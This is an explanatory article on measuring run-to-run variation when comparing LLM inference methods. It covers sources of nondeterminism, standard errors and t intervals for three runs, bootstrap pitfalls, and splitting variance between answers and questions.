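# Comparing LLM Inference Methods from a Few Runs: Standard Errors, Significance Tests and What Three Runs Can Show

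## Why repeated runs give different scores, and what an accuracy figure estimates

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Researchers measure its ability at mathematics, programming or general knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The result is usually reported as accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Accuracy also depends on the inference method, the procedure for getting answers from a trained model. The simplest methods generate one answer per question. Others generate many answers, for example forty, and take a vote, or search through partial solutions and discard the weak ones.

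A run is one pass of an inference method over every question in the benchmark, and the run score is the share of questions answered correctly in that pass. Repeating the run usually gives a slightly different score. So if method A scores 64% and method B scores 62%, A may be the better method, or the difference may only be chance variation between runs.

### How a model writes an answer

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, the decoding software picks one token, and the model begins the next step with that token added to the text.

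Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. The most common way to adjust them is with a temperature, T. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the weight of a token with logit ℓ as exp(ℓ/T), and the token's probability is its share of the total weight. If there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1, these become 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and about 55% and 45% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, which is why "temperature 0" is another name for greedy decoding. Top-p sampling instead draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, say 95%.

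The random draws come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same answer.

One different token can matter a good deal, because every later token depends on it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and a third ingredient, where the model gives "eggs" a probability of 50.0% and "butter" 49.9%. The model then writes text that fits whichever word it picked. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, the choice might be between two approaches, one of which leads to a mistake a thousand tokens later. Often, though, both continuations reach the same final answer, so the text varies more than the score.

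### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding often gives different answers on repeated runs because of rounding, even though it involves no random draws.

Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits and round after each addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three-digit numbers, where 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because of this rounding, the order of additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracts that number, it gets 0, but if it subtracts the enormous number from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model computes its logits from very long sums, so a different order of addition shifts them slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one scores higher.

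Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded such a swap in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one greedy answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" led at the same position by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU), whose results combine in an order that depends on scheduling. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and corrects it. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results, because in the routines that LLMs use to generate text, the order of addition does not depend on which thread finishes first. The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its routines split up their sums differently depending on the size of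 the batch. A user who sends the same question twice can therefore get two different answers because the server was busier the second time.

To see how much this matters, the company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. They then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

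Laboratories differ in more than batch size. Yuan and colleagues kept the model and greedy decoding fixed and tested twelve setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. With the more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text.

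Engineers can now remove much of this variation, but the methods have drawbacks. The 32-bit format roughly doubles memory use and running time. vLLM, a program that serves LLMs, has an optional mode whose output does not depend on batch size or order, but the mode requires a recent NVIDIA chip, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that most workloads ran 25% to 45% slower in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a similar program. Batch-invariant routines can still give different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) removes this difference by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation.

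Researchers disagree about whether exact repeatability is worth having. Thinking Machines Lab treats its absence as a bug to fix. Joshi and colleagues answer that an LLM defines a distribution over outputs, and that insisting on one canonical output hides how the model really behaves. The disagreement matters less than it might seem for comparing inference methods, because a repeatable result isn't necessarily a precise one. Hariri and colleagues point out that a fixed seed allows an exact replay but does not measure variation. Three runs with the same seed on a perfectly deterministic server produce identical outputs, so they give no more information about accuracy than one run. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem either, because it changes the method being measured and may change its accuracy.

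### Standard deviation, standard error and p-value

If a method scores 61%, 63% and 65% in three runs on a benchmark of 200 questions, its mean score is 63%. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far a single run typically falls from the mean. To calculate it, we square the three distances from the mean (2, 0 and 2 points), add the squares to get 8, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root, which gives √(8/2) = 2 points.

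The standard error (SE) expresses how far the mean is likely to be from the value that endless runs would give. It is the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. Twelve runs with the same SD of 2 points would have an SE of about 0.6. "63 ± 2" and "63 ± 1.2" may therefore describe the same three runs, and without a label a reader can't tell whether the number after the ± is the SD or the SE.

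If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The multiplier 1.96 is suitable when the standard error is estimated from many independent observations, such as hundreds of questions, but three run scores are far too few.

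When two methods are compared, the null hypothesis is normally that they do not differ. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, gives a sample sentence reporting that one model beats another by 3.1 points on 1,319 questions, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.0 and a p-value of 0.002. If the two models were interchangeable on every question, a gap at least that large would turn up about twice in a thousand experiments. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally good, so it does not mean there is a 0.2% chance that they are.

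### Accuracy on these questions, or on questions of this kind

All these quantities describe uncertainty about a true value, and a benchmark score can estimate either of two such values. The fixed-benchmark target is the accuracy the method would average over endless runs on exactly these questions. The new-question target is the accuracy it would average on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" in *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its publication on statistical models for AI evaluation.

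The uncertainty in a comparison depends on whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a sample from a larger pool. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, model B answers 52, and each gives the same answers on every run. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, because further runs would repeat the result and the SD across runs is zero. But suppose the questions are a sample from a large pool, half of which A can answer. On another sample of 100, A's score would typically differ from 50 by about 5, so a lead of two questions is almost no evidence of which model would do better on the rest of the pool.

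When a method's score varies from run to run, the same data give two different error bars, one for each target. In the example of three runs averaging 63% on 200 questions, the SE over runs was 1.2 points. This is the right kind of error bar for the fixed-benchmark target, although three runs are too few to estimate it well. The error bar for the new-question target must also include the uncertainty from which 200 questions the benchmark happens to contain. Miller's formula for right-or-wrong scores, √(0.63 × 0.37/200), gives an SE of 3.4 points for a single run. Averaging the three runs lowers it only to about 3.0, because all three use the same questions.

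If we treat the three runs as 600 separate answers, the formula gives 2.0 points, which is too small for new questions and too large for these ones. Miller warns against such pooling because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions.

NIST found the same split between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in real data from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. The ordinary SE, calculated from the spread of results across questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST notes that some pairs of models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

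The right target depends on the claim. Wang accepts the fixed-benchmark target for a driving test with published questions, or for a set of important open problems where the goal is to solve those particular problems. For most benchmarks, he argues, people care about the underlying ability, so an error bar that reflects only repeated runs omits something essential. Miller also takes this view and treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population". Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, instead work with a finite population. To save money, they ask a model only selected questions from a benchmark suite and estimate its accuracy on the whole suite.

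Contest problems aren't drawn at random from a super-population of possible problems, and next year's contest may be harder or test different skills. The new-question error bar is therefore best read as a minimum, since it accounts for random variation in which questions are drawn but not for a change in the kind of question. Still, a paper that recommends a sampler for "mathematical reasoning" after testing it on 30 problems is making a claim about new questions, and the spread of its run scores alone can't support that claim.

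### Samples inside a method are not runs

Many inference methods generate several answers to each question and then choose one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard example, self-consistency. This method samples a number of worked solutions from the model and returns the most common final answer. In the paper's main experiments, each run sampled 40 solutions per question, and the results were averaged over 10 runs. The model therefore wrote 400 solutions to every question, but these produced only 10 run scores, because each vote used 40 solutions. A single run would have given 40 solutions per question but no direct measurement of how much the voted score varies from run to run.

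The number of runs in a set of answers depends on the method being tested. Eighty independent answers to each question make 80 runs of a method that writes one answer, two runs of a 40-answer vote, or one run of an 80-answer vote. In search methods, the candidate answers are not independent even within a run, because they may share an opening or draw on the same limited computing time.

Pass@1 and pass@k are also easily confused. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and researchers estimate it by averaging over runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a certain problem at each attempt. Its pass@1 on that problem is 30%, and averaging over more runs only makes the estimate more precise. Its pass@3 is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The chance that at least two of three attempts are correct is 22%, so if the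 wrong attempts tend to agree with one another, voting makes this model worse on this problem.

Hariri and colleagues sampled 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. Single answers were correct 75.56% of the time, voting across the 80 answers was correct on 78.33% of problems, and at least one of the 80 was correct on 91.67% (pass@80). Matching the pass@80 figure with one submitted answer per problem would require recognising the correct solution whenever it appeared. On about one problem in eight, a correct answer appeared among the 80 but the vote did not select it.

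## What a standard error over three runs can and cannot support

Suppose a method answers the same 500 questions in three runs and scores 71.2%, 73.0% and 72.4%. The mean is 72.2%, the standard deviation is 0.92 points, and the standard error is 0.92/√3, or 0.53 points. In a results table this would probably appear as "72.2 ± 0.5".

With three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the method's accuracy on these 500 questions is 72.2% plus or minus 2.3 points, or 69.9% to 74.5%. Many readers double the SE to get a 95% interval, which here would give plus or minus about one point, less than half the correct width.

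### Why the multiplier is 4.3 and not 1.96

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve. It would be right for three runs if we knew the true SD, meaning the SD that endless runs would show, but we only have an estimate from the same three scores. In 1908 Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, warned that with few experiments this estimate becomes so uncertain that judgments from the normal curve "may become altogether misleading". (Student was the pen name of William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery.)

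Student worked out the distribution that applies when the SD is estimated from the sample. In modern notation, it is the distribution of T, the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, divided by the SE. T takes large values more often than a normal variable does, because scores that happen to lie close together give a small SE, and dividing an ordinary error in the mean by a small SE gives a large T.

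How much more often depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Three runs have two degrees of freedom because the signed distances from the mean always add up to zero. If one run is 1.0 below the mean and another is 0.8 above, the third must be 0.2 above. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives this as the usual reason the SD formula divides by one less than the number of observations.

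Three runs give two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.303. With a standard error of 0.53 points, the interval extends 2.3 points either side of the estimate. *Replicate Error Worksheet* (Morrison, 2020), a form for engineers, lists multipliers of 4.30 for three measurements and 12.7 for two.

For three runs the curve has a simple formula. Student's rule for samples of three is that the true mean lies below the sample mean plus z sample SDs with probability ½ + ½ sin θ, where tan θ = z. The curve is symmetric, so the probability of lying within z SDs on either side is sin θ. Student divided by n rather than n − 1 when calculating the SD, which makes z equal to t/√2 in today's notation. An angle whose tangent is t/√2 belongs to a right triangle with sides t and √2 and hypotenuse √(2 + t²), so its sine is t/√(2 + t²). Therefore

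P(|T| < t) = t / √(2 + t²)

An interval around a three-run mean must extend 4.303 standard errors either side to cover the true value 95% of the time. The common "mean ± SE" has a coverage of 1/√3, or 57.7%, so it misses the true value about four times in ten. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* (Motulsky, 2014) gives the same figure, rounded to 58%, compared with 68% for large samples. An interval of ±1.96 standard errors has 81% coverage, so if it is labelled 95%, it misses the true value 19% of the time instead of 5%.

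The 1.96 interval misses the true mean most often when the three runs happen to give a small SD, which makes the error bars narrow. The interval covers the true mean 95% of the time if the observed SD equals the true SD, 67% if it is half the true SD, and 38% if it is a quarter. A reader can't tell which case applies, since three scores may be close together because the method is stable or by luck.

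The same calculations for other numbers of runs, assuming normally distributed scores, show how quickly the problem shrinks:

| Runs | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Coverage of mean ± 1 SE | Coverage of mean ± 1.96 SE | 95% interval for the true SD, as a multiple of the observed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 50% | 70% | 0.45 to 32 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 58% | 81% | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 63% | 88% | 0.60 to 2.9 |
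| 10 | 2.26 | 66% | 92% | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 32 | 2.04 | 67% | 94% | 0.80 to 1.3 |

Going from three runs to five narrows the typical 95% interval by about half. Most of that gain comes from the smaller t multiplier, and the rest from dividing by √5 instead of √3.

### How poorly three runs fix the SD

The last column of the table concerns the SD itself. Student also derived the distribution of the squared SD of a small sample, which is exponential for three observations. The probability that the observed squared SD is less than x times the true one is 1 − e^(−x). An observed SD below half the true SD means a squared SD below a quarter of the true one, so its probability is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22%.

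The same formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true SD. In 95% of samples, the observed squared SD lies between 0.025 and 3.69 times the true squared SD. Inverting these bounds and taking square roots gives an interval for the true SD of 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed SD. In the example, the observed SD is 0.92 points, so the interval is 0.5 to 5.8 points.

The top of that range isn't possible if the model samples its answers independently. At 72.2% accuracy on 500 questions, the SD across runs can't exceed √(0.722 × 0.278/500), or 2.0 points. This limit comes from the number of questions, not from the three scores. Results for individual questions can give a much more precise estimate of the noise, as the next section explains.

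A smaller SD over three runs is almost no evidence that a method is more stable, though papers sometimes present it that way. If two methods have the same true SD, one observed SD will be at least double the other 40% of the time, and at least triple 20% of the time. The ratio would have to exceed 6.2 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *mmJEE-Eval*, used 32 runs of Gemma3 27B to decide how many runs their benchmark of Indian entrance-exam questions needed. The scores ranged from 28.36% to 31.71%, with an SD of 0.77 points. This is enough runs to estimate the SD properly, and by the last row of the table, the true SD is between about 0.6 and 1.0 points.

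They also calculated that the full width of the 95% interval shrank from 2.97 points at three runs to 1.09 at ten and 0.56 at 28, and they settled on ten runs. The t formula with an SD of 0.77 would give widths of 3.8, 1.1 and 0.6, so the three-run figure is consistent with three scores that happened to lie closer together than usual. Their figure for a single run, 14.1 points, can't be this kind of interval, because an SD can't be calculated from one score. It is about the width that two runs with an SD of 0.79 would give.

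Student described two ways round the problem for routine work, and both carry over to language models. One is to measure the SD once, from many repeats of an experiment, and use it for later short series. With a known SD of 0.77, three runs of Gemma3 27B on this benchmark would have a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.9 points, because the multiplier would be 1.96 again. The other is to combine the SDs from several short series. Three methods with three runs each give six degrees of freedom, which lowers the multiplier to 2.45. Both approaches assume that the SD is the same in every series, but a change of model, temperature or voting scheme can alter it. Student also warned that conditions drift over time, so repeats made close together vary too little.

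### Why resampling three scores does not help

The bootstrap is a popular way to get an interval without assuming a normal distribution. A computer draws a new sample from the observed values, with replacement, so some values can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the sample's mean, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the means, called the percentile interval.

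Three run scores have only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible resamples, so drawing 10,000 just repeats them. One of the 27 contains the lowest score three times. It makes up 1/27, or 3.7%, of all draws, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at the bottom. The lower limit is therefore the lowest score itself, and by the same reasoning the upper limit is the highest. In the example, the interval runs from 71.2% to 73.0%. The 99% interval is exactly the same, which is a sign that the method isn't working.

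We can calculate the coverage of the interval from the lowest to the highest of the three scores without knowing the SD. If the distribution of scores is symmetric, each run has an even chance of scoring above or below the true mean. The interval misses the true mean only when all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%. The coverage is therefore 75%, lower than the 81% from the 1.96 rule. Student found the matching result for two observations from a normal population, where there is "an even chance" that the true mean lies between them.

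The 27 resampled means also vary too little. Their SD is 0.43 points, while the ordinary formula gives an SE of 0.53, because the bootstrap in effect divides by three where the SD formula divides by two. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) says people tend to think of the bootstrap for small samples and classical methods for large ones, which it calls "backward" because the percentile interval is too narrow when samples are small. These objections don't apply to resampling the 500 questions, which is a different procedure with far more data.

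A related method estimates the SE for a small number of runs by drawing subsets from a longer series. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) ran each prompt ten times on AI search engines and measured how often the answers mentioned a given brand. They then drew subsets of one to nine runs without replacement and found an average SE of 0.370 for one run, 0.081 for seven and 0.041 for nine. They caution that these are lower bounds and that fresh runs would give a "somewhat higher" SE.

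The shortfall is larger than that suggests. Any two subsets of nine from the same ten runs share at least eight runs, so their averages will be close. Nine fresh runs would have an SE of about 0.370/√9, or 0.12, three times the reported figure. Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs partly because their SE falls below 0.10 at seven, but it would take about fourteen independent runs to reach that level.

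### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, argued about small numbers of runs well before LLM researchers did. In that field, a run means training an agent from scratch with a new random seed. This can take days, so researchers often published averages of five runs or fewer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm, with identical settings and different seeds, split into two groups of five. A t-test across the whole course of training found a difference between the groups with a p-value of 0.0016. A false difference can therefore look convincing, but this example doesn't show how often that happens, because it comes from only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

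Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured the frequency of false positives. They first compared "Algo1" and "Algo2" on a simulated running task, with five seeds each, without telling the reader that both were the same implementation of the same algorithm. The p-value was 0.031, and a bootstrap interval for the difference also excluded zero.

Next they took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups of equal size, and counted how often each test gave a significant result. The rate should have been 5%. With five runs per group, the bootstrap's false positive rate was about 10%. The rate for Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different SDs, was closer to 5% but still somewhat above it. They suggested that the remaining excess may arise because the scores' distribution has two peaks. They advised preferring Welch's test and not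 bootstrapping fewer than 20 runs.

The stricter test can miss real differences when there are few runs. When Colas and colleagues compared two different variants of the algorithm with five seeds each, the bootstrap found a difference and Welch's test did not (p = 0.1). With ten seeds each, both tests found it, so the difference was probably real and five seeds were too few for Welch's test to detect it. A small pilot study can also lead researchers to underestimate how many runs they need. In one calculation by Colas and colleagues, each algorithm needed 17 runs, but using an unluckily low SD from a five-run pilot would have given 7.

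The problem persisted after that debate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) said it could not recommend a specific number of trials. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a two-point gain takes about 99 seeds per method when the standard deviation across runs is five points.

LLM inference methods are easier to compare than trained agents, for two reasons. Running a fixed model again usually takes far less compute than another training run. Each run's score also averages hundreds of right-or-wrong results, so the distribution of run scores is much closer to normal than that of the final rewards of a handful of trained agents.

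### What three runs do establish

The mean of three independent runs is an imprecise but unbiased estimate of the fixed-benchmark target, but only if the researchers report every run. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 SDs above the true mean, or about 0.8 points in the example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* found that picking the top runs was "not uncommon" in its field.

The t interval's stated coverage also holds on a large benchmark. The interval assumes that run scores are normally distributed. Three scores are far too few to check this, but it is a reasonable expectation because a run score is the average of many separate results, and such averages tend towards a normal distribution whatever the chance of success on each question. This requires enough questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, since the others add the same amount to every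 run. A true SD of 0.92 points on 500 questions would require at least 84 such questions, which is more than enough.

Student's theory still works well when the data depart modestly from a normal curve. He tested it on the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals, randomly divided into 750 samples of four. Neither measurement was exactly normal, but the ratio of each sample mean's error to the sample's SD closely followed the curve he predicted.

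The same exercise revealed a problem that also affects small benchmarks. Student had heights only to the nearest inch, so sometimes all four men in a sample had the same recorded height, which made the SD zero and the ratio infinite. Scores on a 30-problem contest move in steps of 3.3 points. If the true SD is 1.5 problems, or 5 points, three runs will give identical scores about 4% of the time. The SE is then zero and the interval has no width, even though the method is noisy. Even when the scores differ slightly, the steps make the SD unreliable, and the normal curve describes the scores poorly when only a few problems have uncertain outcomes.

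Three runs can also be enough to detect a large effect. The interval in the example, 69.9% to 74.5%, is enough to reject a claim that the method averages 80% on this benchmark. Motulsky gives a similar example with two groups of three measurements each. With means of 100 and 135 and an SD of 5 in both groups, the 95% interval for the difference is 24 to 46, which is convincing evidence of a big effect. With the same number of measurements but means of 1,000 and 950 and SDs of 100, the interval is −177 to 277, and the data "lead to no useful conclusion at all". The means differ by seven SDs in the first case and by half an SD in the second.

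*Know when your numbers are significant* (Vaux, 2013) advises biologists with only two or three results to plot the individual points instead of error bars, because error bars and p-values may mislead. For an LLM evaluation, listing the scores as "71.2, 73.0, 72.4" takes little more space than "72.2 ± 0.5", avoids any doubt about what the ± means, and lets readers calculate any interval. Readers would still have to judge for themselves how far the mean might be off, so the t interval is worth giving as well.

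### What the error bar leaves out

A standard error over three runs measures only variation between the runs, so it leaves out the effect of anything they had in common. If the software that extracts final answers rejects a correct format, all three scores are too low by a similar amount, and they may still agree closely. An early textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, warned that a standard error "can give no evidence" on whether a sample is biased or representative. Similarly, runs on one server with one batch size give little evidence about the score on other hardware, where rounding may differ.

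All three runs used the same 500 questions, so their standard error leaves out the variance from sampling questions, which is usually the largest source of variance it omits. The wider t interval doesn't correct for this, because its extra width accounts only for uncertainty about the SD across runs. It is still an interval for the accuracy on these 500 questions.

For new questions, Miller's formula gives an SE of 2.0 points for a single run and about 1.9 for the average of the three runs. The 95% interval is then roughly plus or minus 3.6 points, compared with plus or minus 2.3 when calculated from the three scores alone. More runs would barely reduce the SE for new questions. If the true SD across runs is 0.92 points, a hundred runs would lower the SE over runs to 0.09, but the SE for new questions would still be about 1.8.

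## Separating variation between answers from variation between questions

The three scores in the last example, 71.2%, 73.0% and 72.4%, summarise 1,500 results, one for each of the 500 questions in each run. Suppose the method answered 323 questions correctly in all three runs and 102 incorrectly in all three, and had mixed results on the other 75. We can estimate the SD across runs from the number of mixed questions, which gives 1.0 point and is far more reliable than an estimate from the three scores. This narrows the 95% interval for accuracy on these 500 questions from plus or minus 2.3 points to plus or minus 1.1, without more runs.

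We get this estimate by splitting the variance of a score (its squared SD) into one part that comes from the answers and another that comes from the questions.

### The variance of a score over N questions and R runs

Let p be the probability that a method answers a particular question correctly on one attempt. If a correct answer scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). The variance is zero if the method always succeeds or always fails on the question, and is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. The average score over R independent attempts has variance p(1 − p)/R.

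Some questions are harder than others, so p also varies between questions. The question-sampling variance is the variance of p across the population of questions. The answer-sampling variance is the average of p(1 − p). By a standard theorem, the law of total variance, the average of R attempts at a randomly drawn question has a variance equal to the question-sampling variance plus the answer-sampling variance divided by R. A score averages N questions, and if these are independent draws, the variance falls by a factor of N:

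Var(score) = (question-sampling variance + answer-sampling variance / R) / N

More questions reduce both terms, but more runs reduce only the answer-sampling term. For the fixed-benchmark target, the variance consists of the answer-sampling term alone, which is p(1 − p) averaged over the benchmark's questions and divided by N × R.

Miller and Wang both use this decomposition. So do Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, who ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Their terms differ, and NIST has a fourth set:

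| Term used here | Miller | Wang | Zhou and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-sampling variance | variance of the conditional mean | data variance | epistemic component | between-question component |
| Answer-sampling variance | mean conditional variance | prediction variance | aleatoric component | within-question component |

With right-or-wrong scoring, the two components have a known sum. A single attempt at a randomly drawn question succeeds with a probability equal to the method's accuracy, so its variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Setting N and R to 1 in the formula gives the same variance as the sum of the two components. Therefore

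question-sampling variance + answer-sampling variance = accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

At 72.2% accuracy the total variance is 0.201. Two sets of questions with equal accuracy have the same total, but it can be split differently between answers and questions. NIST found that a group of LLMs averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next than on the logic questions, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

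### Estimating run noise from mixed results

We don't know p for any question, only the share of runs in which the method got it right, p̂. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) is too small as an estimate of the answer-sampling variance, for the same reason that the SD formula divides by one less than the number of observations. Zhou and colleagues use the unbiased version:

answer-sampling variance ≈ the average over all questions of R/(R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

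A single run can't give an estimate, because R − 1 is zero. With two runs, a question contributes 1/2 if one attempt was right and the other wrong, and nothing if the results agree, so the estimate is half the disagreement rate. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that two independent attempts at a question disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one attempt. Two runs are therefore enough for an unbiased estimate, however difficulty varies across the benchmark.

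With three runs, each mixed question has a variance of 1/3. In the example, 75 of the 500 questions are mixed, so the average answer-sampling variance is 0.15/3, or 0.05. The SD across runs is √(0.05/500), or 1.0 point, and the SE of the three-run mean is 0.58 points.

This estimate is precise because it comes from a count of 75. If we repeated the whole experiment, the count would vary with an SD of at most √75, or about 9, which puts the true SD across runs between about 0.9 and 1.1 points. The three scores alone gave an interval of 0.5 to 5.8 points for this SD. The t multiplier of 4.3 allowed for that uncertainty. We can now return to 1.96, which gives the interval of plus or minus 1.1 points.

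In a simulation with 100 questions and 5 runs, Wang estimated the squared SD across runs both from the five run scores and from the question-level results. The estimates from the run scores had about 500 times the variance of those from the question-level results. Five scores have only four degrees of freedom however long the benchmark is, whereas each question whose result can vary between runs adds information about the noise.

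The factor of 500 is a favourable case, because every question in the simulation had a 50% chance of a correct answer. If the chance were 90% or 10% on every question, the factor would be about 33. In the example with 75 mixed questions and three runs, it is at least 75.

The question-sampling variance also needs a correction. The values of p̂ are more spread out than the values of p, because each p̂ comes from only a few attempts and so includes random error. To correct for this, we subtract the estimated answer-sampling variance divided by R from the variance of p̂ across questions. Wang tested a version of this correction for the difference between two models, drawing five answers per question from a pool of 1,000 real answers to each MATH500 question. Without the correction, the typical error in the question-sampling variance was 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions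 doesn't help, because the bias is in the same direction on average.

### A limit on the SD that readers can check

Question-level results are often unavailable, but a published table usually gives the accuracy and the number of questions. These are enough to calculate the largest possible SD across runs. Since the question-sampling variance can't be negative, the answer-sampling variance can't exceed accuracy × (1 − accuracy). If the attempts are independent, it follows that

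SD across runs ≤ √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / N)

For 30 questions, the limit is 9.1 points at 50% accuracy and 7.3 points at 80%. A method reaches this limit only if it has the same chance of success on every question. In the 500-question example, the estimated SD of 1.0 point is half the limit.

The limit applies to the true SD, and an SD calculated from a few runs can exceed it by luck. With three runs, the observed SD is more than 1.7 times the true one about 5% of the time, so an observed SD of up to about 16 points on 30 questions is not surprising. But suppose a table reports "72.2 ± 6" for three runs on 500 questions and labels the 6 as an SD. That is three times the limit, which would happen by chance in about one table in 10,000. Either the label is wrong or the runs differed in something other than their random draws.

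Yuan and colleagues found a 9-point SD across hardware setups on AIME'24. This is close to the limit, so rounding made scores vary about as much as if a coin toss had decided whether each answer was correct.

### Disturbances that affect a whole run

Wang notes that the question-level estimate is valid only if the random draws for different questions are independent. Separate sampling seeds meet this condition, but a disturbance that affects the whole run violates it. Suppose server conditions shift a method's accuracy on all questions together, with an SD of 2 points from run to run. If answer sampling adds noise of 1 point, the true SD is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points. The question-level estimate would stay close to 1.0 because such small shifts hardly change the number of mixed questions.

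Only the spread of the run scores can reveal this kind of disturbance, so it is worth calculating the SD both ways. In the example the two figures are 0.92 and 1.0, which gives no sign of a problem, but three runs are a weak test. With three runs, the SD of the scores must be at least 1.7 times the question-level figure for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and a disturbance with an SD of 2 points would reach that threshold only 55% of the time.

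Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, found evidence of such disturbances in a commercial service. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no long-term trend, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages. Together, the cycles moved the score by 0.14 between peak and trough. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may switch to cheaper processing when demand is high, though they couldn't observe this directly. The experiment used only one problem and one model, so it doesn't show how far a benchmark average would move.

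If researchers launch three runs within the same hour, even the spread of the run scores won't reveal a daily cycle. Zhou and colleagues found that average pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points across their five runs, no more than expected by chance. But each provider received all five runs in a single batch job and could process them in any order, so this comparison could not detect drift over the hours a job took. They recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the runs. When researchers compare two methods, alternating the methods' runs also makes slow drift affect both about equally.

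Stored answers cause the opposite problem. If a server returns a saved response instead of generating a new one, every run has the same answer and the answer-sampling variance appears to be zero.

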